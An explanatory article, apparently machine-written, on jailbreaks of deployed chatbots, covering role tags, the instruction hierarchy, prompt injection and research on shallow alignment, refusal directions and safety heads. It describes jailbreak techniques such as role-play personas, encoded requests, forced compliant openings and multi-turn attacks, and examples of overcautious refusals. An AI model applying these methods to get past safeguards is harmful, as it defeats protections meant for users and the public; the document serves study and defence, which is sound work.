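# Jailbreaking deployed chatbots: causes, diagnosis, reporting and repair

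## How a deployed chatbot works and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot that gets past its safeguards and elicits output the developer meant to block. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs that learn what tends to come next in a huge body of writing and then write text piece by piece. Their developers want them to answer almost any question but refuse some, such as requests for help building weapons or breaking into computer networks. People have been finding ways around these refusals since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

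A deployed chatbot consists of a model and the product around it. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that the Spec covers only the model. The product also includes memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. Bad output can start in any of these parts, including the model, and an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next.

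### One request through the system

Suppose a garden shop runs an assistant on its website. The shop is the operator, which means it pays a developer for access to a model and builds its own product on top. A customer types, "What will kill the slugs on my lettuces without hurting my dog?" The question is harmless but concerns poison, so handling it involves most parts of the system.

Much of the answer depends on work that the developer finished months earlier. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast collection of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to make the right token more likely. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text. It has learned facts about slug pellets and dogs, along with plenty that the developer would rather it did not pass on. It has also learned errors,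 so it may fluently describe a dangerous pellet as safe.

In safety training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on conversations to behave as intended and to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the result as a model that plays only one participant in a conversation, the assistant. Anthropic bases this training on a long statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* that this text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but they warn that the behaviour may not always match it.

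Safety training does not reliably remove what a model learned in pretraining. A model that refuses to explain something can often still explain it, and jailbreaks exploit that gap. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models stray from the intended behaviour. Training lags behind the latest edition of the Model Spec, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that do not carry over to new cases. On jailbreaks in particular, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes them to a conflict between ability and safety, and to safety training that does not cover everything the model can do. With the slug question, the more likely failure is excess caution. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to treat a request as harmful because of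 its superficial features, and the word "kill" is one such feature.

When the customer presses Enter, the shop's software places a system prompt in front of the question. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, such as the name of the shop, the tone to take and perhaps an order to stick to gardening. Most of these instructions are routine. For example, Lawfare quotes a line from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model to leave out bullet points and bold type when a user asks for plain formatting. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of that system prompt. A system prompt is much easier to change, because an operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Lawfare adds that some companies keep theirs private. If the garden shop does so,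 the customer has no way of knowing whether its assistant has been told always to recommend the house brand of pellets.

The software also attaches role tags, markers that show where each stretch of text came from. OpenAI has five: system (OpenAI itself), developer (the operator, so the shop's system prompt arrives under this tag), user, assistant (the model's own messages) and tool (the output of a program). The tags matter when instructions conflict. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in this order, with the strongest at the top:

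1. root rules in the Model Spec, which nobody can override in a conversation, OpenAI included
2. system rules and system messages
3. developer messages
4. user messages
5. guidelines, which context alone can override, as when a request to talk like a pirate permits swearing
6. tool output, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text, which have no authority at all

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to this order.

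Models learn the ranking in training, but they don't always follow it. Tags and text reach the model as one long sequence of tokens, and a model can misidentify who is speaking. It also cannot check who is typing, and OpenAI acknowledges that in applications built by other companies the assistant cannot tell whether there is a separate end user. When a conversation grows longer than the model can process, ChatGPT drops part of the history, and the user may not notice. A customer who mentioned the dog fifty messages ago could get an answer that ignores it.

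If the model needs to look something up to answer well, it writes a request to a tool, such as a search program. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation under the tool tag, and the model continues. Here the result might be the shop's stock list and a web page about slugs. The page could be out of date, and it could also contain a line telling AI systems to praise one brand. OpenAI wants its models to disregard such a line, since retrieved text has no authority unless a higher-ranking party has granted it. In one example in the Model Spec, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a stray request to send private data to a stranger. The model is meant to summarise the article and ask whether the user really wanted the data sent.

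Many current models then write a reasoning trace, working text in which the model might compare two products and notice the dog. OpenAI hides this text from users and operators, though it sometimes shows a summary. It says it does this because the trace may contain material that would break the rules in a final answer, and because competitors could learn from it. A misread instruction or a false premise can cause errors in the trace, just as it can in the answer. Outsiders see at most a summary, so they often cannot find the step where the error occurred.

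Safety classifiers monitor the exchange from outside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model released that June, describes them as smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful requests and outputs and block the response when they find one. They miss some harmful content and block some harmless content. To miss less, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that users would find the extra false positives frustrating. A classifier for dangerous chemicals with a margin that wide might well block the slug question.

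How wide the margin should be depends on the subject. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often use the same skills, and Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. They also block a large fraction of low-risk work. Benign tasks like debugging should pass, and blocking one is probably a false positive.

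The last part is the log, the provider's stored record of prompts, outputs, tool calls and configuration changes. If a customer complains that the shop's assistant recommended something poisonous, an investigator would start with the log. Providers do not keep everything forever, and business customers often prefer that they keep little. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model to study and counter jailbreaks, and concedes that the policy is a real disadvantage with customers. If an attack is discovered 40 days after it happened, investigators may have much less to examine.

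### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The word is older than chatbots. It probably comes from Unix computing, where a "jail" confines a program to one part of the file system and a jailbreak gets it out. Owners of iPhones took it up after 2007 for removing the restrictions that Apple had built into the phone, and players of games consoles used it in the same way. The comparison with chatbots is loose. Someone who jailbreaks a phone alters the software on a device they own. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot leaves the model exactly as it was, and has to get past the safeguards again in the next conversation, on the provider's computers and usually in the provider's logs. (With models whose files anyone can download, people can also strip out the refusals by editing the model. That takes no special prompt, so it falls outside the definition.)

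Whether something is a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant to block. The same paragraph about network security can be an ordinary answer from one model and the result of a successful attack on another with stricter safeguards. Some people also use the term for getting a chatbot to disclose its system prompt, but Anthropic, which publishes its own system prompts, does not try to prevent this.

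A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few similar ones, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of blocked requests. Anthropic adds a lesser grade, the minor jailbreak, which gets past a classifier but reaches only the probably harmless material in the safety margin. There is less agreement on how wide a range a universal jailbreak must cover. In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic meant a method that opens up many kinds of cyber task. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, grades breadth by whether a method works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field or for many across several fields. So a company's report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak may apply only to the field the testers were working in.

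CNAS gives "Do Anything Now", a role-play prompt that ChatGPT users shared in 2022 and 2023, as its example of a universal jailbreak. It told the chatbot to play a character without restrictions, and users could attach it to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or sex. CNAS writes that early systems were trivial to jailbreak. Developers have since trained their models to resist this kind of trick, and the 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant not to let a user confuse it into adopting a persona that would change how it applies the rules.

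### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or a user profile. The line about slug pellets on the web page would be one if the assistant obeyed it. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is often the victim of a prompt injection and may never see the hidden instructions.

Willison (2024), who had popularised the term "prompt injection" two years earlier, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, depend on how the prompt is assembled. Prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. Under these definitions, a user who types a message to override the shop's system prompt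 is also injecting, so prompt injection covers more than hidden instructions. The US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection in a taxonomy of attacks. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called this a misclassification. Figures for "prompt injection" from different sources may therefore cover different kinds of attack.

The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no such separation. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models do not enforce a security boundary inside a prompt. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion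 over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency as concluding that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

### Three causes of bad output

Say the shop's assistant recommends a pellet that poisons dogs, and a screenshot of the reply spreads online. There are at least three ways it could have come about:

- The customer manipulated the assistant, perhaps over twenty messages that the screenshot leaves out. Jailbreaks belong here. Prompt injection is manipulation too, but by a third party.
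- The operator's own instructions produced the reply. The system prompt said to push the house brand, and the model did as the shop wished.
- The model made an unprovoked error and mixed up two products.

News reports often merge these three cases, and the final message may look identical in all of them, but the remedies differ. Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks won't fix a badly written system prompt, and an operator who blames "hackers" for a plain error will leave the error in place. A reasonable check is to ask the question again in ordinary words, in a fresh conversation, with and without the system prompt. Because a model's answers vary between runs, this check takes several repeats to be informative. The causes can also combine, as when an operator's loose instructions make it easier for users to provoke harmful replies. This possibility matters for the hostile posts Grok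 produced in 2025.

OpenAI instead sorts the risks by what went wrong in the model's handling of the task. Its categories are misaligned goals (a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes the files), execution errors (a wrong dose of medicine) and harmful instructions that the assistant follows. This groups prompt injections with innocent misunderstandings, since both leave the model pursuing the wrong objective, and it doesn't distinguish a user's harmful instructions from an operator's. These categories may suit people who train models, but an investigator also needs to know where the instruction came from.

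### Kinds of evidence

Research on jailbreaking draws on six kinds of evidence, and they answer different questions.

- Controlled experiments change one feature of a prompt or a model and hold the rest still. They are the best way to learn why an attack works, though often on smaller models than the ones people use.
- In a red-team test, authorised attackers try to break a particular system. The result shows what skilled people managed with a given amount of time and access. If they find nothing, a better attack may still exist.
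- Usage records, such as stored conversations and forum posts, show what people actually try and how often. They miss whatever nobody recorded.
- Interviews can bring out motives and working habits, as far as people remember them and are willing to talk.
- A case report reconstructs one incident. It can establish what happened on that occasion, if the logs survive and the company shares them, but not how common such incidents are.
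- Mathematical arguments address whether any defence of a certain type could stop every attack. Their conclusions hold for real chatbots only as far as the assumptions do.

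## Experiments on the weaknesses that safety training leaves

In early 2023, jailbreaks seemed to be unrelated tricks that users shared online and developers blocked as they came up. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that many of them exploit two weaknesses that come from how developers train chatbots. Other researchers have since looked inside models for the mechanisms behind refusal. They worked mostly on small models that anyone can download, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to deployed chatbots.

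### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Training teaches a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually don't conflict. When a customer asks the garden shop's assistant how to water lettuces, for example, one answer satisfies all three. An attacker who exploits competing objectives writes a prompt that makes them conflict. The model can then refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or by breaking off a text where few writers would, and sometimes it complies with the harmful request instead.

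Mismatched generalization is a gap between what pretraining covers and what safety training covers. Pretraining includes rare languages, computer encodings and odd formats. Safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them ordinary requests in ordinary prose. A model can therefore understand a harmful request written in a form where it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all commercial models from the spring of 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming, which safety training should have covered. They put each request to the models in 30 ways, including asking directly, and read the answers themselves. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best single attack got answers to 94% of them from GPT-4 and 84% from Claude. For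 every request, at least one attack worked on each model.

An attack may work only on the small set of requests its designers used to develop it. To check for this, the team ran its three best attacks on 317 new requests, which it did not look at until it had collected the answers. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of the requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The team counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The figures therefore measure how often refusals failed, and are only weak evidence of how much harm the answers could have done.

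Comparing prompts that differ only in the feature thought to make a jailbreak work gives better evidence of the cause than high success rates, which don't establish it on their own. One attack told GPT-4 to begin its reply with words that seldom precede a refusal, and it worked on 22% of requests. The rate fell to 6% with a neutral opening. Another attack gave style instructions that a typical refusal would violate. It worked on 25% of requests, and on none when the team reversed the instructions. Both results fit the competing objectives explanation well.

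Comparing models is the most telling way to see mismatched generalization. When the team wrote requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests, a weakness that the less capable model lacked. Role-play attacks, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, so greater ability did not make a model more vulnerable to every attack.

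Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but other kinds of attack still succeeded. There is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play setting, so it may have learned to recognise the setting better than the harm.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not remove either weakness. The method used to train InstructGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, partly rewarded the model for staying close to its pretrained version, which built in a trade-off between safety and pretraining. Safety training also has more to cover as models learn more skills. The team argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A weaker filter that cannot read an encoding cannot detect harmful requests written in it.

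The theory also has a weakness. Almost any successful attack can count as mismatched generalization after the fact, because its success implies that safety training had not covered it. Testing the idea properly would require knowing what the safety training contained, which the developers of GPT-4 and Claude had not published. The team acknowledged that it could confirm its hypotheses only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes mismatched generalization to overfitting, in which the model learns the patterns in its safety examples too closely and misses harm that comes in other forms.

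The categories remain useful for people who build defences. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 earlier methods for detecting or blocking jailbreaks. It classifies 18 of them as addressing attacks that exploit competing objectives, but only 10 as addressing mismatched generalization.

### Shallow alignment

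At each step of an answer, a model gives every possible next token a probability. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied where in an answer safety training changes these probabilities. They used two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, whose files anyone can download. Each has a base version, from before safety training, and a chat version, from after it.

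The team collected 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each. It then had both versions read the answers token by token and compared their predictions for what would come next. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the chat version gives a token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the base version gives it *q*(*v*), then

KL = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)], summed over all tokens *v*.

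The result is zero when the two versions make the same predictions, and it grows as their predictions diverge. It was high for the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much lower after that, where the chat version's predictions were close to the base version's.

Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment. It can look safe in tests because of how probabilities multiply:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token).

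Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of starting a certain harmful answer and, once it has started, an 80% chance of finishing it. The chance of the whole answer is then 40%. If safety training lowers only the chance of starting, to 0.1%, the chance of the whole answer falls to 0.08%. But if something gets the model past the first token of that answer, it still has an 80% chance of finishing it.

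Whether a model refuses also depends heavily on how its answer begins. The chat versions began with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable", on about 96% of the harmful requests. The team made the base versions begin with similar phrases and then let them continue. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Neither base version had been through safety training, so they had learned this pattern from ordinary text, in which people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

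The opening tokens can also lead a model into a harmful answer. When given the first five tokens of one, the chat version of Llama went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. This links shallow alignment to competing objectives, since a model's tendency to continue a text is strongest once the text is under way. It also helps explain why repeated sampling can defeat a refusal, as one answer in many may happen to begin differently.

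The team traced the problem to the training examples. People who write model answers for safety training don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then change their minds. The later stage of training scores answers the model writes itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a bad beginning from which it could learn to recover.

So Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples. They trained the chat version of Llama further on 256 cases in which a harmful answer breaks off, sometimes after as many as 100 tokens, and turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests so that the model would stay helpful. Afterwards the two versions' predictions differed much deeper into the harmful answers, and attacks worked less often:

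| Weakness exploited | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Model continues a harmful answer, 5 tokens in | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Model continues a harmful answer, 40 tokens in | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings gets past the refusal | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Computer-optimised text makes a refusal less likely | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the repair. Optimised text still worked on almost one request in five, which is the least encouraging result in the table (last row). The repaired model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples. Whether repairs like this can keep up with new attacks is a question for the discussion of patching.

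*Any-Depth Alignment*, a follow-up from 2025, suggests that models often recognise harm even when they fail to act on it. The paper examines a model's internal activity at the role tag that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted partway through a harmful answer. The signs of harm at that tag were easy to read, and they became clearer the further the answer had gone.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current models as shallowly aligned, though it cites Qi and colleagues' paper for this. Its method trains a model to assess the request and reach an explicit decision before answering. Most of the change from training occurs in the assessment and around the decision, so safety depends less on the first words of a refusal.

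### The refusal direction

Qi and colleagues studied what models write. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the computation that comes before the writing. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer. One can picture such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful requests tend to land in one region and harmless ones in another, an arrow from the average harmless point to the average harmful point gives a direction:

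*r* = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests).

The team calculated such arrows for 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 requests of each kind, and chose the arrow that controlled refusal best in each model. When the team erased the part of the activations that lay along the arrow, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. When it added the arrow instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to give three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

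The researchers changed the activations and saw the behaviour change, so this is evidence of causation as well as correlation. Erasing the direction barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions in which some questions come close to topics that models refuse.

One of the team's own results fits the idea of a single direction less well. With the direction erased from Llama-2 70B, harmful test requests succeeded 62.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 4.4% of the time with the model's default one, which contains safety guidelines. Something else was still holding back harmful answers. The Qwen models showed no such effect.

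Arditi and colleagues examined how a jailbreak prompt affects the refusal direction, using one string of optimised text that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests. Adding the string to the prompt reduced activity along the direction to about the level of a harmless request. Attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use, shifted from the harmful request to the string. Random text of the same length had no such effect. The experiment covered only one string and one small model, and it did not fully explain how such attacks work.

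They also noted an apparent conflict with another team's finding that this kind of attack barely changed a model's representation of harm. Later work by Zhao and colleagues reconciles the two results. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), they found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different positions in the prompt. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction in place, so the model still represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway.

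Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, questioned whether refusal has only one direction. They searched for directions by optimisation instead of taking the difference between two averages. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, they found cones, or sets of directions fanning out from one point, in which any direction controlled refusal. They also looked for directions that work independently. Because later layers of a model can mix the effects of directions at right angles, they required that an intervention on one direction leave the other undisturbed. They still found several directions that met this requirement.

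In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked beyond refusals of harmful requests to other kinds, such as declining a physical task the chatbot can't do. They calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. In the model they mapped in detail, many of these directions were clearly different. Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

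With the safety direction erased, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core with more specialised features around it. The original finding still describes a working way to control refusal, but it is too simple an account of how models refuse. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) extracts refusal directions from the newer Qwen3-8B and from Llama-3.1-8B.

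A detector can use the direction to block prompts that move a model's activity suspiciously towards or away from refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested one that compares activity with a refusal direction at a few chosen layers. Attackers who knew everything about the model and the detector both evaded detection and got a harmful answer in 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, another small open model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the layers that best reveal danger vary between models and even between prompts, so a detector that checks only a few fixed layers can miss signs of danger in the others.

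### The conflict between continuing and refusing

Wei and colleagues had inferred from models' behaviour that the tendency to continue a text competes with refusal. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (March 2026), Deng, Yang and colleagues looked for the internal mechanisms behind this competition in two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared prompts that the models refused with closely matched prompts that triggered the tendency to continue. Because the attack depends on where the user's turn ends, it also relates to how models mistake who is speaking.

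The team used path patching to find the parts responsible. They ran a model on both prompts, copied the activity of a single attention head from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Most heads made little difference, and in Llama the few that mattered were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 of 32.

The team then switched off the important heads one at a time. The attack worked more often without some of them, so the team concluded that these heads had been helping the model refuse and named them safety heads. It worked less often without others, which the team named continuation heads. Strengthening the heads had the opposite effect. On one set of 100 harmful requests, the attack normally succeeded against Llama 58% of the time. It succeeded 16% of the time with three safety heads at five times their usual strength, and 92% of the time with three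 continuation heads at that strength.

This is the most direct evidence so far that competing objectives correspond to something physical in a model, but it has limits. The models could write only 32 tokens per answer, so the figures mostly measure whether a model began to comply. Qi and colleagues' findings about first tokens suggest that such a short test may also overstate the importance of an answer's opening. The experiments covered only one family of attacks, so they don't show whether others, such as role-play or long conversations, cause the same conflict between objectives.

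The safety heads also did different things in the two models. To separate recognising harm from refusing, Deng and colleagues told the models to reverse their usual replies, accepting harmful requests and declining harmless ones. Switching off Llama's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, while Qwen identified 97.1% with or without its safety heads. When the team made Qwen's safety heads much stronger, its score fell to 44.6%, apparently because it started refusing requests that the task told it to accept. Safety heads therefore seem to help Llama detect harmful requests and help Qwen refuse them. A repair that works for one model may need adjusting for another, even when both have seven billion parameters and fail the same test.

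### Which findings hold for deployed models

Outsiders can test a commercial chatbot's behaviour by sending it prompts, but they normally can't see its activations, and they don't have the version from before safety training needed for a token-by-token comparison. Researchers have therefore checked the behavioural findings on deployed models much more widely than the explanations.

The broadest of these checks is *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026), a survey that also reruns existing methods under common conditions. It tested 13 published attacks on ten models, five of them closed. The table gives the success rates of five of the attacks, labeled by the weakness they exploit, and the average over all 13.

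| Weakness exploited | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 235B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing from a compliant opening | 95.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Weak refusals for encoded requests | 9.5% | 20.5% | 50.0% | 15.5% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Weak refusals in some languages | 68.5% | 47.0% | 28.0% | 13.0% | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| Attention to a harmless-looking task | 83.0% | 66.0% | 81.0% | 27.0% | 79.5% | 68.5% |
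| Weak refusals over many turns | 70.0% | 68.0% | 64.5% | 25.0% | 35.5% | 53.0% |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 59.2% | 41.6% | 61.8% | 23.6% | 23.2% | 16.8% |

(The paper's text puts Claude's average at about 17%, but the 13 individual results come to 23.2%.)

These numbers support Wei and colleagues' claim that scale alone does not help. Qwen3 has about 29 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B and did worse on average. DeepSeek-v3, which is larger still, averaged 61.6%. Xu and colleagues credit the better results of models such as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to training models to reason about safety before answering, extensive red-teaming and several layers of protection. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary these factors separately.

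Mismatched generalization also appears in the closed models. Encoded requests worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than four times as often as on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow them, as was the case in 2023. They almost never worked on o1-mini, so a capable model need not have this weakness. Every model remained vulnerable to attacks over many turns, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to safety training that consists mostly of short exchanges.

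The evidence on continuation is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models in general share a bias towards continuing text, and the attack that relied on this bias transferred between models better than any other. But it almost never worked on Gemini, Claude or o1-mini. Those models may have deeper safety training, or the attack may have lacked information it needed, since it optimises against internal signals that closed models mostly hide. The study also excluded attacks that start the model's answer for it, which would have tested shallow alignment most directly. Qi and colleagues had noted in 2024 that Anthropic let customers do this with Claude and that other researchers had already exploited it, but they measured the depth of safety training only in open models.

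No comparable outside check exists for the refusal direction or the competing heads. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and warned that their result might not hold for proprietary or later models. Deng and colleagues tested none larger than seven billion. Even the behavioural results are becoming dated, since the newest models that Xu and colleagues tested came out in 2025. A developer could settle much of this by running Qi and colleagues' comparison on its own current model, because it has both the activations and the version from before safety training.

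## Experiments on how models misread who is speaking

Safety training teaches a model what to refuse. A deployed chatbot must also judge whose instructions to follow, and experiments show that it often gets this wrong too.

### One sequence of text

The garden shop's chat window shows the customer's question and the assistant's reply in separate boxes, but the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens divided by role tags. It processes every token in the same way, so it has to learn from training which parts of the text have authority.

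Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace role tags to a formatting habit. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so around 2020 people got useful answers from it by writing their prompts like a script, with a speaker's name before each line. ChatGPT turned those names into tags that software inserts. Developers later added tags for tool output and reasoning traces as new products needed them.

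*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern chatbots separate messages with special tokens that only the software can insert. If a user or a web page supplies the same characters, the software turns them into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore always identify the speaker by finding the most recent special token and reading the role that follows it. Even a tiny network could do this. In ordinary training conversations, however, cruder methods work almost as well, because short requests usually come from users and blocks of data usually come from tools. Training therefore does little to push a model toward the reliable method.

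### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared the chatbots of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrative rights. They proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the system first, then the user, then tools. OpenAI's present order is a more complex version of this ranking.

A lower-ranking instruction still counts if it is compatible with those above it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, express this as a formula. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting from the top. Then

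*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some reply satisfies both, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the shop's system prompt restricts the assistant to gardening. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the assistant should reply in Spanish, but only about gardening. If the customer asks for tax advice, no reply can satisfy both the shop and the customer, so the assistant should follow the shop's rule. Read literally, the formula would also let the assistant follow an instruction on a web page to praise one brand of pellets, because no higher-priority instruction forbids it. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore any instruction it found while browsing or using tools.

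The team built two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they had a model write a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and placed the parts at different ranks. The model in training then had to fulfill the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it had to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or refuse if it could not proceed otherwise. To get realistic conflicts in web pages, the team trained another model to insert instructions into search results and rewarded it whenever it misled the target model.

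The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had only the general training. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the team had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the examples. Merely explaining the ranking in the system prompt helped much less. The trained model produced more false positives on harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues also expected powerful attacks to keep working.

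### Whether models obey the ranking

Early results from outside OpenAI were poor. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 by putting one instruction in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message. The instructions conflicted over simple matters, such as the language or length of the reply, and involved no trickery. When the models received only one of the instructions, they followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When they received both, they followed the system prompt from 9.6% of the time, for a Qwen model, to 45.8%, for GPT-4o mini.

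By mid-2026 the best models did far better, but others still failed most of the time. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions for the security company HiddenLayer. Overall compliance with the ranking ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of tests, but resisted instructions in tool output in only 69.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all the instructions in tool output, while Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4%. A model could do well against users but much worse against tool output, as Grok 4.20 did with scores of 92.7% and 61.2%.

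Models resisted instructions in tool output to disclose information 80.3% of the time, but resisted instructions to change the language, wording or layout of an answer only 49.8% of the time. This may be because models have learned to recognise typical attacks, such as data theft, better than they have learned that tool output has no authority.

A model might favour the system prompt because of its tag, its place at the start or its official wording. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these possible causes by testing 14 open-weight models with the wording of each instruction fixed, changing only how it reached the model. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the instructions came in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. The Qwen models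 usually followed later messages over an operator's instruction at the start, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the operator's instruction when they acted at all.

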